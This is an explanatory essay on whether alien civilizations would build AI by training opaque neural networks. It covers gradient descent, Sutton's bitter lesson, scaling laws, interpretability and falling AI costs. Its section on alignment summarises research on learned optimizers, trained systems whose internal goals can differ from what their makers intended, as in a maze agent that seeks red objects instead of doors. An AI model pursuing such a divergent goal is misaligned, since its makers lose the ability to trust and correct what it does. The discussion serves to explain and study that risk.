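# Would other technological species also reach artificial intelligence by training systems they cannot read?

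## The question and the ideas it needs

Humans build their most capable artificial intelligence (AI) by training. A computer repeatedly adjusts the numbers inside a system so that the system scores better on data or tasks. Engineers choose the data, the scoring rule and the general layout, but not the numbers, which nobody can yet fully read. It is an open question whether other technological species would build AI this way. Here, a technological species is any species, on Earth or elsewhere, that can build general-purpose computers.

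Training is an odd way to make a mind compared with how engineers usually work. The 2026 essay *What Even Is This Timeline* describes an alternative in which engineers know how every part of the human brain works and can write code that does each part's job in purer form. According to the essay, people instead became very good at fitting flexible statistical models to data, while learning almost nothing important about intelligence that theorists had not known in the 1960s. The essay holds that a mature civilization would have gone about it differently. That may be right, but search (trying or adjusting many candidates and keeping those that score better) may also be so much easier than insight that maturity makes little difference. The computer scientist Richard Sutton's 2019 "bitter lesson", that general methods using more computation beat built-in human knowledge in the long run, supports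 this possibility.

### What one known case is worth

We know of only one technological species, and it trained its AI. It is hard to judge how much this one case shows about others, and the same difficulty arises in estimating how common life is. To illustrate it, Balbi and Lingam (2023), in *Beyond Mediocrity*, imagine an urn with a great many red and white balls in unknown proportion. If someone draws one ball and it is white, that is some reason to think white balls are common. But suppose you sleep while someone draws ball after ball, and they wake you only at the first white one. You would see a white ball whether the urn was nearly all white or held just one white ball, so you learn next to nothing about the proportion from its colour.

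Life on Earth is like the second story, because observers can only find themselves on a planet that has life. This is an observation selection effect, a bias that arises because only some worlds have observers. *Origins of Life* (2017) expresses this as a ratio of one, since the evidence is equally probable whether life is rare or common.

Balbi and Lingam took three priors (a prior is the probability a person assigns before seeing the evidence) and used each to compute a lower bound, at 95% confidence, on the chance that life appears on a habitable planet. If the Galaxy has ten thousand habitable planets, the bound is about 5 in 100 with the optimistic prior, about 5 in 100,000 with the neutral one, and about 4 in a million billion with the pessimistic one. The optimistic bound was already about 5 in 100 before they included the evidence.

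The human case is a little better as evidence about AI, because a species can wonder about its route to AI whatever that route is. This makes it closer to the first story, a single fair draw. If *p* is the share of technological species that take the training route, updating on one draw means multiplying the prior weight on each value of *p* by *p* itself, then rescaling. If every value of *p* was equally likely beforehand, the median estimate rises from 0.5 to 0.71. If each power of ten had equal weight, down to a floor of one in a million, the median ends at 0.5. For a pessimist whose prior weight falls off as 1/*p*², with the same floor, the median rises from about two in a million to one in a thousand, a large shift that still leaves the pessimist thinking that training is rare.

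Even this assumes too much, since it treats humanity as a random pick from some well-defined class of species, and Balbi and Lingam doubt that there is an obvious class. A firmer answer requires understanding why training worked on Earth and whether the same causes would operate elsewhere.

### Convergent routes

In biology, convergence means that separate lineages independently evolve the same feature, as insects, pterosaurs, birds and bats did with flight. In this report, a route is the kind of method a species first uses to obtain minds more capable than its own natural ones. Similarly, a route is convergent if most technological species would take it first, despite their different biology and history.

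"Kind of method" is meant loosely here. Lineweaver (2007), in *Paleontological Tests*, describes a dispute in which the astronomer Carl Sagan asked only for functional equivalents of humans, meaning any creatures able to build and operate radio telescopes. Similarly, a species would be training a system if its machines adjusted thousands of flow rates in a chemical computer until the computer solved problems, even if nothing in it resembled a neural network.

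Sagan thought evolution showed a general trend toward intelligence. The biologist Ernst Mayr replied that only one of more than 28 animal phyla had clearly evolved it. Lineweaver agrees with Mayr, and one of his reasons applies well beyond brains. People choose which trait to track after they know which species has the most of it. Noses lengthen steadily along the elephant's ancestry, but this is not evidence that noses generally tend to get longer. A history of computing written backward from today's neural networks could likewise make one path look like a general trend.

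His other reason concerns independence. Eyes evolved many times on Earth, but this is weaker evidence of convergence than it seems because the lineages share so much history. By Lineweaver's rough figures, they shared ancestors for about 3.5 billion years and have evolved separately for only about 500 million, so their eyes evolved from much the same genes and light-sensitive proteins. AI companies are even less independent, since they read the same papers, hire from one another and train on much the same internet data. A dozen of them training large networks therefore counts as roughly one independent example.

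(Lineweaver's own conclusion, that human-like intelligence is not a convergent feature of evolution, bears on how many technological species exist. It leaves open what such a species would do once it had computers.)

It is easy to slide between three different claims here:

- Most technological species would build AI. An article in Scientific American suggests something of this sort when it describes organic human-level intelligence as perhaps "generically, just a brief phase" before machines take over. A person can believe that without any view about how the machines come to exist.
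- Most would build it by training.
- Most would end up with the same kind of mind.

A species might build AI by careful design, which would fit the claim that other species build AI but count against the claim that they do it by training. Two species might both train their AI and get very different minds, since the data and scoring rules would come from different worlds. Quite different methods could also conceivably lead to similar minds, if hard problems have few good solutions.

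The probabilities of these claims also multiply. Suppose, with invented figures, that 70% of technological species get AI before anything else on the list below, and that 70% of those get it by training. Then training comes first for 49% of species, so it falls just short of being a convergent route even though each step was likely.

### Four routes

In *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*, published in The Conversation, the philosopher Nick Bostrom described five paths: borrowing principles from the brain, working from pure mathematics, brute computational search, copying a brain, and making people smarter first. Four routes are enough here, because they need to differ only in how much the makers understand and where the mind's goals come from. Bostrom's brain-inspired and brute-force paths mostly fall under training, because he worries that either could succeed without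 the builders fully understanding what they had built.

| Route | Method | What the makers understand | Source of the mind's goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained opaque system | Adjust a system's numbers automatically until it scores well | The procedure and the scoring rule; the finished mechanism only in part | Whatever training instilled, which the scoring rule shapes but does not spell out |
| Transparent designed system | Write or choose each part for a reason the makers can state and check | Each part and what it contributes | The makers write them in |
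| Brain emulation | Scan a particular brain and simulate it in enough detail that it behaves as that brain would | Cells and connections; not necessarily how they add up to thought | The person whose brain it was |
| Self-enhancement | Raise the species' own intelligence by genetic, medical or electronic means | Which interventions work; perhaps not why | The species' existing nature and upbringing |

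Bostrom thought the mathematical path would be more likely than the brain-inspired one to force programmers to understand what they were doing, so he preferred it. In his view, brain emulation would need very sophisticated technology but no deep theoretical breakthrough.

Work on one route can advance another. Bostrom expected emulation research to contribute to brain-inspired AI before it produced a faithful copy of anyone, and he expected enhanced humans to reach machine intelligence sooner. *A Visualization of Nick Bostrom’s Superintelligence*, a summary of his book, shows biological enhancement perhaps yielding a weak form of superintelligence on its own while also speeding up AI and emulation. So for some species, there may be no clear answer to which route came first.

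### Training with one weight

The simplest kind of search needs no mathematics. Cold Takes' *Supplement to “Why AI alignment could be hard”* illustrates it with tic-tac-toe. The search starts with a random strategy, changes a handful of its moves at random until a new version beats the old one, keeps that version, and repeats. This works, but it wastes a lot of tries. Gradient descent, the method used to train today's large models, uses calculus to work out which way to adjust each of the model's numbers before changing it.

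Suppose a system has one adjustable number, or weight, *w*, and multiplies its input by *w*. The training data consist of one example, in which the input is 2 and the right answer is 6. Training starts at *w* = 1.

1. Run the system. The output is 1 × 2 = 2, which is 4 too low.
2. Score the error. A common penalty is the square of the error, here 16.
3. Find the gradient, which is how fast the penalty changes as *w* rises. Calculus gives 2 × (output − target) × input, or 2 × (−4) × 2 = −16. The minus sign means that raising *w* lowers the penalty.
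4. Step against the gradient. With a step size of 0.05, the new weight is 1 − 0.05 × (−16) = 1.8.
5. Run the system again. The output is 3.6, which is 2.4 too low, and the penalty has dropped to 5.76.

A second step takes *w* to 2.28 and the penalty to about 2.07. Each step removes 40% of the remaining error, so *w* closes in on 3. (With a step size of 0.3, the first step would have overshot to 5.8 and nearly doubled the penalty. Much of the craft of training lies in avoiding that sort of thing.)

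Nobody wrote the 3 into the system, but anyone who looks at the finished weight can see that it triples the input. This is no longer true once the system has two weights and multiplies the input by both. Weights of 3 and 1 solve the problem, but so do 1.5 and 2, or −6 and −0.5. The pair that training reaches depends on the weights it started with, and neither weight can be understood without the other.

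Llama 3.1 405B, a language model from Meta, has 405 billion weights. *A Full Description of an LLM*, from the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes it piece by piece. The model splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and looks up a list of 16,384 numbers for each one. It passes these lists through 126 layers of arithmetic, then assigns a probability to each of the 128,256 tokens that might come next. Training penalizes the model according to how little probability it gave to the token that actually came next. An algorithm called backpropagation carries the error back through the layers and computes a gradient for every weight. Training then uses the gradients to adjust each weight slightly and repeats the process. Meta trained the model on 15.6 trillion tokens, which took about 38 septillion computations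 (38 followed by 24 zeros).

Engineers choose the layout, but they too sometimes work by trial and error. One component of Llama's layers came from researchers who tested many variants of a formula and kept what worked best. They attributed its success to "divine benevolence" and offered no other explanation.

### Having every number and no explanation

Meta published Llama's 405 billion weights, so anyone can download them. Soares timed himself reading aloud the first 32 of the 16,384 numbers for the word "right". Reading all of them would have taken him over 17 hours, and he expected to learn nothing from it about what the word means to Llama.

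Knowing every weight in a trained network explains little about how it works. *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* (2024) distinguishes the trained network, which is opaque, from the training procedure, which is transparent enough that students in a first course often write their own version. Zednik (2019), in *Solving the Black Box Problem*, offers two reasons for the opacity. Weights interact nonlinearly, so the effect of one depends on many others, as in the two-weight example but with vastly more of them. And the things an explanation would need to mention, such as the network's representation of some abstract property, often do not line up with individual weights, so knowing the weights is knowledge at the wrong level. *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, compares this to explaining a car's differential in terms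 of quantum fields, which is correct physics but doesn't tell the person asking how the gears work.

The same page gives Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov, as a contrast. Its engineers could have said what every number in it meant, because they would not have included a number without knowing its meaning.

"Transparent procedure" needs a qualification, though. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026) argues that learning can be opaque even to someone with full access to the learning mechanism. A person can follow the rule at every step and still not know why training produced this network rather than another.

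People can read parts of trained systems through interpretability, the research that tries to find out what such systems represent and compute. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a case they admired. Language models used to answer that 9.11 is bigger than 9.9. Researchers at the laboratory Transluce looked at which internal signals were strongest when a small Llama model made this mistake, and found some related to dates, the September 11 attacks and Bible verses, where 9.11 does come after 9.9. When they suppressed the signals for dates and verses, the model answered correctly. Yudkowsky applauded the work but noted that the same fault would have been trivial to fix in a five-line program.

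Estimates of how far this can go differ a good deal. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Amodei reports that his company, Anthropic, found over 30 million readable concepts in one mid-sized model, out of perhaps a billion or more. He bets that reliable diagnosis of even very advanced systems is five to ten years away. Yudkowsky and Soares guess that the field is between a fiftieth and a five-thousandth of the way to where it needs to be. Neither estimate is based on a measurement of the whole. In September 2026, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* quoted Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment stress-testing at Anthropic, saying that auditing models was "starting to get really hard" and would need new techniques, including interpretability.

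### Opaque to whom?

The philosopher Paul Humphreys gave the definition of opacity that most later writers start from. A process is opaque to an agent at a given time if the agent does not then know all the elements that matter for explaining it. It is *essentially* opaque to that agent if the agent's nature makes such knowledge impossible. San Pedro, in *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity*, adds that both kinds come in degrees. A process can be more opaque to one agent than to another, and it can become less opaque to an agent over time.

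A system is opaque, in the sense of the table above, if its makers cannot tell from its inner parts why it does what it does. Another species might be able to tell. It might have a better theory of what training produces, which humans could in principle also learn. Or its members might be able to hold thousands of interacting quantities in mind at once. San Pedro's account implies that an agent's nature can limit how far opacity can be reduced for that agent, and another species might be able to reduce it further than we can. Zednik points out that "impossible" here means impossible in practice, given limited time, money and computing power, so better tools can make it possible to understand some of these systems.

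So a species could train its AI the same way humans did and, unlike humans, understand the resulting system.

### Alignment, and two senses of "optimize"

Alignment is the match between what an artificial mind pursues and what its makers intended. In *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2024) refer instead to goals aligned with human interests, which suits AI built on Earth but is awkward for AI built by another species. Defining alignment by the makers' intentions works for any species, though it does not guarantee that those intentions are good.

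On the design route, the makers write a goal into the system. When they train a system instead, they write a scoring rule, which leaves open what the system will pursue, if anything. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) illustrate this with a bottle cap in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. Somebody optimized the cap to keep water in, but the cap is not itself an optimizer, because it doesn't search through options. Likewise, gradient descent optimizes an image classifier, which usually just classifies images. But training could also produce a network that compares possible plans and picks the one that scores best by its own standard. That network would be a learned optimizer, and its standard could differ from the one its makers used to train it.

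Their toy case is an agent that learns to navigate mazes and earns a reward for reaching a door. Every door in training is red, so an agent that seeks doors would get the same score as one that seeks red things, and the makers could not tell which they had. In a maze with blue doors and some red clutter, the first agent would go to the doors and the second to the clutter.

Natural selection is also a search, and it produced optimizers. To a first approximation, it favoured organisms that passed on their genes, but it produced human brains, which plan toward many other goals and sometimes decide against having children. Hubinger and colleagues offer this as an evocative analogy and, to some extent, an existence proof, though they do not expect the analogy to hold up under intense scrutiny.

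## Why search over learned systems overtook hand-built ones

The idea of teaching a machine instead of programming it is almost as old as the computer. The mathematician Alan Turing (1950) proposed it in the paper that introduced the imitation game, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in a typed conversation. He arrived at the idea by working out how long it would take to program the machine by hand.

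### Sixty workers for fifty years

Turing first estimated how long a program a machine would need to play the imitation game well. Estimates of the brain's storage capacity ranged from ten billion to a million billion binary digits. He favored the low end, supposed that most of the storage held visual memories, and said he would be surprised if the machine needed more than a billion digits, half his figure for the Encyclopaedia Britannica. He wrote about a thousand digits of program a day. At that rate, he reckoned, about sixty people could write the program in fifty years if they discarded none of their work.

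The arithmetic is correct. A billion digits at a thousand a day would take one person a million days, or about 2,740 years without days off. Finishing in fifty years would take about 55 people, or 80 if they worked 250 days a year.

The same calculation gives a far larger number for a current model. Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download, has 2.8 trillion weights. It is a further-trained version of Kimi K3, and Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* specifies the same number of weights, stored at four binary digits each. That makes 11.2 trillion digits, about 11,000 times Turing's figure. At his pace, typing them in would take some 614,000 people fifty years, or Turing's sixty people about half a million years.

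A species that cared enough could put 600,000 people on the project, but they wouldn't know what to type. Training may also use far more digits than a mind needs, and a well-designed mind might fit into Turing's billion digits. So the labour estimate shows why people wanted another method, but it doesn't show that designing a mind by hand is hopeless.

Turing's other method was to write a program for a child's mind and then educate it. He hoped a child's brain was like a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets", so that the program could be short. He didn't expect the first attempt to succeed, so the experimenter would build one child machine, see how well it learned, then change it and try again. Turing compared this to evolution. The machine's structure corresponded to hereditary material, changes to it corresponded to mutations, and the experimenter's judgment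 corresponded to natural selection. He expected this process to be faster than evolution, because an experimenter who traces a weakness to its cause can probably think of a change that would fix it.

The layout that people chose for Kimi K3 fits in a short table: 93 layers, 896 blocks of weights called experts, 16 of which the model selects for each token, and a couple of dozen other entries. They left the values of its 2.8 trillion weights to be set by training.

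Turing also noticed a limit on teaching by reward. If a teacher can only reward and punish, the pupil receives at most one bit of information per reward or punishment, so Turing wanted other channels as well. Training a system to predict text avoids much of this limit. Telling Llama 3.1 which of its 128,256 possible tokens came next can convey up to 17 bits, and a page of text contains hundreds of tokens.

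Turing expected learning machines to be opaque. He wrote that the teacher of such a machine would often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside", though still able to predict its behaviour to some extent. In ordinary computing, by contrast, the programmer works hard to keep a clear picture of the machine's state at every moment. Turing used the teacher's ignorance to answer the old objection that a machine can do only what people know how to order it to do.

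He left open how much to build in at the start. The child machine might be as simple as possible, or it might begin with a complete system of logic. (His own experiment with a child machine taught it a few things, by a method he thought too unorthodox to count as much of a success.)

### Sutton's argument

Much of the later history of AI can be read as an argument over that choice. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) describes four stages that recur in this history. Researchers first build their own knowledge of a problem into a program. This helps in the short term, and they enjoy it. Eventually progress levels off, and the built-in knowledge starts to get in the way. A breakthrough then comes from people who instead found a way to use more computation.

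Sutton's explanation is that researchers plan as though the computation available to them will stay the same, in which case adding human knowledge would be one of the only ways to improve a program. But computation gets exponentially cheaper, and vastly more of it becomes available over a period only slightly longer than a typical research project. Researchers could in principle add knowledge and also develop general methods that use more computation. Sutton thinks that in practice working on one takes time from the other, people get attached to their approach, and programs full of human knowledge become too complicated to benefit from general methods.

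He gives four cases. In chess, most researchers tried to capture how people understand the game, and they were dismayed when Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997 by massive search on special hardware. The same thing happened in computer Go twenty years later. Researchers had worked hard to avoid search by using human knowledge and the game's special features, but their efforts proved irrelevant or counterproductive once others applied search at scale. Programs also learned to judge positions by playing against themselves.

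In the 1970s, the US military research agency DARPA sponsored a speech recognition competition. Some entrants used knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract. Others used hidden Markov models, which use statistics to infer the probable sequence of words from a sequence of sounds. The statistical entrants needed much more computation, but they won, and deep learning later moved further toward statistics and computation. In computer vision, early researchers wrote programs that looked for edges, for solid shapes called generalized cylinders, or for hand-designed descriptions of distinctive points in an image. Neural networks replaced these methods. They kept convolution, which applies the same small filter at every position in an image, and a few assumptions about which changes to an image don't matter.

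In *Richard Sutton*, a September 2025 interview by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sutton recalled that researchers used to call search and learning "weak methods" because they relied only on general principles, and called methods rich in human knowledge "strong". He said the weak methods have "totally won".

"Search" here means two things. Deep Blue searched through possible moves during play, using rules that people had written. Training searches through possible settings of a network's weights, and the resulting network then plays the game. Sutton's lesson covers both kinds of search, but only training produces an opaque system.

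### Cheap computation and complicated minds

Sutton's argument rests on two premises: computation keeps getting cheaper, and the contents of minds are so endlessly complex that nobody could finish writing them down. On another planet, either premise could be true without the other.

The first premise is partly about physics, which would be the same for any species. Physics has to allow computing hardware to shrink a great deal before it reaches a limit, and it has. In rough notes on Sutton's essay, the physicist Michael Nielsen guesses that computation per unit of cost may still increase by a factor of a million or more, though he expects Moore's law (the steady exponential improvement in chips) to slow gradually over several decades.

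How quickly learned systems overtake hand-built ones depends on someone paying for the computation. In a 2026 essay on Sutton, the economics website Econlib argues that a method's ability to scale becomes visible only after investors have made enough computation available. It compares today's spending to the Manhattan Project, which people doubted mainly because it seemed too expensive. Humans had reasons to spend on computation that had nothing to do with AI, such as the market for graphics chips.

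How fast computation gets cheaper matters a lot to Sutton's argument. Suppose a team's built-in knowledge makes its program as good as a rival's general method running on ten times the computation. If the price of computation halves every two years, the rival can afford the extra computation in under seven years. If the price falls by 2% a year, this takes about 114 years. Sutton's lesson that general methods ultimately win is true in both cases, but in the second a researcher could spend a whole career building in knowledge and never learn it. Nielsen complains that Sutton's "ultimately" could mean five years or a hundred. That is a serious gap when the question is which route a species takes *first*.

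(A slow fall in prices might also just mean a slow history. A patient species could wait 114 years, provided that nobody finished a designed mind in the meantime.)

The second premise looks more like a fact about the world. Sutton tells researchers to stop looking for simple ways to think about space, objects, other agents or symmetries, because these are part of an arbitrary, complex outside world. He says they should build in only the methods that can discover such things. In the interview he adds the "big world hypothesis", which holds that the world is too large for anyone to supply in advance what an agent will need to know about its own part of it. Other species live in the same universe and would have their own clients, workplaces and neighbours to learn about, so there is no obvious reason their world would be smaller.

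But this premise holds better in some subjects than in others, even on Earth. Nielsen quotes the physicist Kyle Cranmer, who says that some problems in particle physics are close to hopeless for standard deep learning until researchers build in the relevant symmetries. Learning them from data seems to take enormously more data and computation. Danilo Rezende of DeepMind agreed, and suggested that Sutton's lesson applies more where human knowledge is weak or hard to put into mathematics. Sutton lists symmetries among the things to leave out, but he allows convolution, which builds in the assumption that a cat is the same kind of thing in either half of a picture, and that is a symmetry.

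The premise that a mind must contain a great deal also doesn't imply that the mind must be unreadable, since an encyclopedia is enormous and anyone can read it. Showing that a mind must be unreadable takes a further argument, which belongs with the discussion of transparent designed systems.

### Scaling laws

For a few years, researchers thought they could state precisely how much more computation would buy. Kaplan, McCandlish, Henighan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that a language model's errors fell along smooth curves as they increased its size, its data and its computation. Hoffmann, Borgeaud, Mensch and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, then trained over 400 models and fitted this formula:

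*L* = 1.69 + 406.4 / *N*^0.34 + 410.7 / *D*^0.28

*N* is the number of weights and *D* the number of training tokens. *L* is the loss, which training is meant to reduce. Here it is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the correct next token, averaged over many tokens. The 1.69 is the loss due to unpredictability in the text itself, which no model could remove. The other two terms are the added loss from having a finite model and finite data.

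The formula predicted, surprisingly, that a smaller model trained on more text would outperform DeepMind's existing model, Gopher, with about the same training compute. Gopher had 280 billion weights and was trained on 300 billion tokens, for which the formula gives a loss of 1.69 + 0.052 + 0.251, or about 1.99. For a model with 70 billion weights and 1.4 trillion tokens, it gives 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163, or about 1.94. At that lower loss, the typical probability given to the right token should rise from about 13.6% to 14.4%. Hoffmann and colleagues built the smaller model, called Chinchilla, and it beat Gopher on a wide range of tests. The largest model used to fit the formula had about 16 billion weights, so the prediction was an extrapolation to a model more than four times that size.

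Kaplan and colleagues had recommended that someone with ten times the computation make the model 5.5 times larger and use 1.8 times the data. Hoffmann and colleagues corrected this, concluding that model size and data should grow in equal proportion, by about 3.2 times each.

Besiroglu, Erdil, Barnett and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, then found errors in this correction. They reconstructed the data from one of the Chinchilla paper's charts, and the published formula fitted it poorly. The stated margins of error were also implausibly small, since they would have required over 600,000 training runs and the Chinchilla team had probably done fewer than 500. The refitted formula has larger constants, and its predicted loss falls more steeply as data increases. It predicts a loss of about 2.00 for Gopher and 1.97 for Chinchilla, so the smaller model still does better, but by half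 the margin the original formula predicted.

Developers now train smaller models on more data than the formula recommends. The formula minimizes the cost of training a model to a given loss, but companies also pay every time someone uses the model, and a smaller model costs less to run. Meta trained Llama 3.1 on about 38 tokens per weight, compared with 20 for Chinchilla.

The returns in these formulas diminish quickly. Under the 2022 version, halving the model-size term takes nearly eight times as many weights, and halving the data term takes about twelve times as much text. Progress by this means alone therefore requires huge increases in computation, so the cost of computation matters again. The constants apply to one kind of network trained on human-written text. Other species might well find similar curves, since diminishing returns of this shape are common, but nobody has the data to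 predict their exponents. A lower loss also means only that a model predicts text better, and the formula doesn't predict what else the model will be able to do.

### What a given score costs

More recent evidence measures abilities more directly. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), written for the research group Epoch AI, tracks the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games over three years. That cost fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, a version of OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, another OpenAI model did as well for 0.04 cents a question.

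The price of reaching a given score fell faster for mathematics (16- to 19-fold a year) than for games (7- to 10-fold). It fell fastest just after the score first became possible, at about 75-fold a year, and slowed to 4.7-fold two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium for a new ability before competition and better technology bring the price down.

Other estimates vary widely. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites one that prices fall 10- to 1,000-fold a year, depending on the level of performance, and another that found 24.5-fold on one mathematics test and only 3.2-fold on a second. Prices may also understate costs. Nils Lehr, a reader of the Epoch article, pointed out that AI companies make large losses, so investors may be paying for part of the apparent progress.

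Roodman and Bye say that the price of AI is falling six times faster than the price of computation. If they are comparing exponential rates, computation got cheaper by a factor of only about 1.5 a year, or about 2.4 over two years. The cost of a given score fell by a factor of 169 in the same period. So cheaper computation, which Sutton called the ultimate reason for his lesson, explains only a small part of this fall. The rest presumably comes from better training methods, more economical models and competition.

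These figures don't refute him, because they are about repeating old abilities cheaply, while his essay is about how systems reach new ones. At the frontier, computation seems to matter more. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a report that Google DeepMind commissioned, calls increases in computation the key to AI progress, though it lists new algorithms and data as crucial too. Still, AI progress here involved much more than cheaper chips, so another species might not reach AI just by waiting for chips to get cheaper.

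### A test meant to resist scale

The ARC-AGI tests are a good check on whether trained models do more than remember, because the researcher François Chollet designed them to defeat systems that rely on having seen many examples. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after some change. The solver has to work out the rule, which differs from puzzle to puzzle, and apply it to a new grid. If training produced only elaborate memory, we would expect trained models to stay bad at these puzzles.

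Learned systems did badly at first on the second and third versions of the ARC-AGI test. *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet et al., 2025) reported that OpenAI's o3 scored 3% on the second version. *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes results from ARC Prize, which runs the tests, showing that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 95.8% by November 2026. The third version replaces the grids with small interactive worlds. When that version launched in March 2026, ARC Prize reported that people could solve all of the worlds and that the best models scored under 1%. Eight months later, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% with the standard setup and 100% with one adapted for OpenAI's models.

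This is strong evidence that trained systems had not reached a natural limit. It is weaker evidence that more computation caused the improvement, because the scores don't separate the effects of larger training runs, better methods, and practice on similar puzzles. And the difference between 70.3% and 100% came from the setup around the model.

### Whether Sutton picked his cases

By 2019, general methods had already outperformed hand-built ones at chess, Go, speech and vision, so choosing them as examples afterwards invites the same complaint Lineweaver made about elephants' noses. Nielsen names some problems that don't fit the pattern. Nobody makes a pocket calculator or an operating system by training a neural network to behave like one. In factoring large numbers, better algorithms that people understood have contributed far more than faster chips. One could reply that these aren't AI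 problems, but Nielsen thinks this just defines AI as whatever explicit methods are bad at.

Results that came after Sutton's essay are the best answer to the concern that he picked cases to suit his argument. Econlib cites language, where researchers had long relied on grammatical rules and symbolic structure, while GPT-3 and its successors used a generic design with vast amounts of data and computation. This surprised Sutton, who told Patel that language had seemed different and that nobody expected neural networks to be so effective at it. The ARC-AGI results came later still, on a test whose designer was trying to produce the opposite outcome.

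Operating systems have also become a more complicated example. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes a model that does coding work ranging from small repairs to whole projects, so a trained system can now write the sort of program Nielsen had in mind. Training has taken over some of the programmer's work, but the programs are still made of explicit rules that people can read.

Nielsen's examples don't settle whether general intelligence is more like recognizing a cat or factoring a number. People were able to find compact ideas for factoring. If intelligence has them too, another species might find them before its computers are fast enough for training. Human history can't rule this out, although on Earth people first reached artificial intelligence through search, after decades of looking for compact ideas had not produced it.

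### The human design inside the winners

Deep Blue, Sutton's first example of a general method, combined search with expert knowledge of chess. It examined about 200 million positions a second at its peak, but Nielsen points out that it judged them with roughly 8,000 features, many based on that expert knowledge. One feature concerned rooks placed behind a pawn of their own side. If the pawn had a chance to capture an enemy pawn, the rook got about half the credit it would have had on an open file. Deep Blue's builders said this feature was critical in the second game of the 1997 match.

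DeepMind's AlphaZero later dropped all such features. It started with only the rules of chess, Go and shogi, played against itself, and quickly became better than any human. This is the pattern Sutton describes. But building in knowledge was worthwhile while computation was scarce. Nielsen guesses, though he admits he has no evidence, that AlphaZero's approach would have lost badly to Deep Blue in 1997 because the computers of the time were too slow for it.

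Today's models also contain human design. Their layers use attention, a mechanism that lets each token draw on information from the others. Kimi K3 uses one kind of attention in 69 layers and another in 24. Companies have people rate a model's answers and train it on the ratings, and they give it tools such as web search. Even Sutton credits researchers. He told Patel that nothing in gradient descent makes a network generalize well to new situations, and that the networks that do so generalize well because people kept adjusting the design until they found one that worked.

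Deep Blue's rook rule encodes a fact about chess, while attention encodes no facts about any particular subject and works for both poetry and chemistry. Brent Buckner, commenting on the Econlib essay, argued that searching for better general learning methods does not refute the bitter lesson. This seems right, since Sutton asks researchers to build in exactly such methods. The essay rightly describes human insight as having moved from encoding intelligence to shaping and steering systems that learn.

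So another species would also need good ideas to reach artificial intelligence by training, and it could lack them even with plenty of computation. Those ideas don't make the trained systems any more readable, since people can know why they chose attention without knowing what a particular model uses it for.

### Computation that people could follow

Deep Blue won by using more computation, yet its engineers knew what its numbers meant and could in principle trace the lines of play behind any move. So a species could rely on computation as heavily as Sutton recommends and still understand its systems.

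Search is unusually easy to set up in chess, because the rules determine exactly which positions can follow from the present one and experts could write down a tolerable way to score them. Go positions were harder to score, so programs had to learn a value function (a way of estimating from a position who will win), and much of the opacity came from that function. In most practical problems, both predicting what will follow and scoring it are harder than in Go. No set of rules determines what will happen if you change jobs, for example. A system that plans in the real world needs a model of the world and a way of judging outcomes, and if Sutton is right about complexity, people can't write out either in full.

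This is why opacity on Earth came with learning rather than with computation itself. A species that found good ways to write down world models, or that used its computation to search among programs it could read, might get the gains from computation that the bitter lesson describes and still understand its systems. How realistic that is depends mostly on the second premise and very little on the price of chips.

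### Sutton's doubts about language models

People often cite *The Bitter Lesson* as the reason to build ever-larger language models, but Sutton, who wrote it, isn't convinced. The title of Patel's interview has him calling them a dead end, but that is Patel's wording. Sutton argues in the interview that language models use massive computation but are also a way of putting in a great deal of human knowledge, namely everything that people have written. Adding more of that knowledge makes them better, which feels good, as it did in chess. He expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake language models, which would be another instance of the bitter lesson.

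Part of Sutton's complaint is that a model trained to imitate text has no goal. It learns what a person would say in some situation, but not what the world would do in response. Sutton thinks that without a goal there is no right or wrong thing to say, so there is nothing for knowledge to be about. Patel answered that imitation could be the starting point. Once a model can get some answers right, trainers can give it tasks with real outcomes and let it learn from those. Sutton granted that one can always start from human knowledge in principle, but said that in practice this has always turned out badly because people get locked into that approach.

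The evidence so far favors Patel's side. Kimi K3.1 Pro is a language model that Moonshot trained further on hundreds of kinds of task by reinforcement learning, in which a system tries things and is rewarded for what works. According to the company, each increase in this second stage of training brought steady gains. Sutton's prediction could still come true, because nobody has yet built a system as capable as these language models that learned from experience alone. He also told Patel that the lesson itself was an observation about one 70-year period and needn't hold for the next 70 years.

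On the question of other species, the two sides disagree less than they seem to. Both expect the most capable minds to come from training, and a network that learned everything from its own experience would be no easier to read than one that started by learning from text. If anything, Sutton's version would be easier for another species to follow, because it wouldn't first need to produce a vast online collection of text.

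## Whether other species would find the same ideas

A species with plentiful computation and a complicated world would have good reasons to train its machines, but someone would still have to think of doing it. On Earth, that took people who had calculus and computers and wanted to adjust a great many numbers at once. Other species might have different ideas because their bodies, senses and histories would differ from ours, but they could still arrive at the same ones if only a few ideas work.

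### Minsky's two reasons

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, thought other species would find the same ideas. In *Communication with Alien Intelligence* (1985), he argued that people could talk with any intelligent aliens who wanted to cooperate, because both would think in similar ways. He admitted that his arguments for this were very weak.

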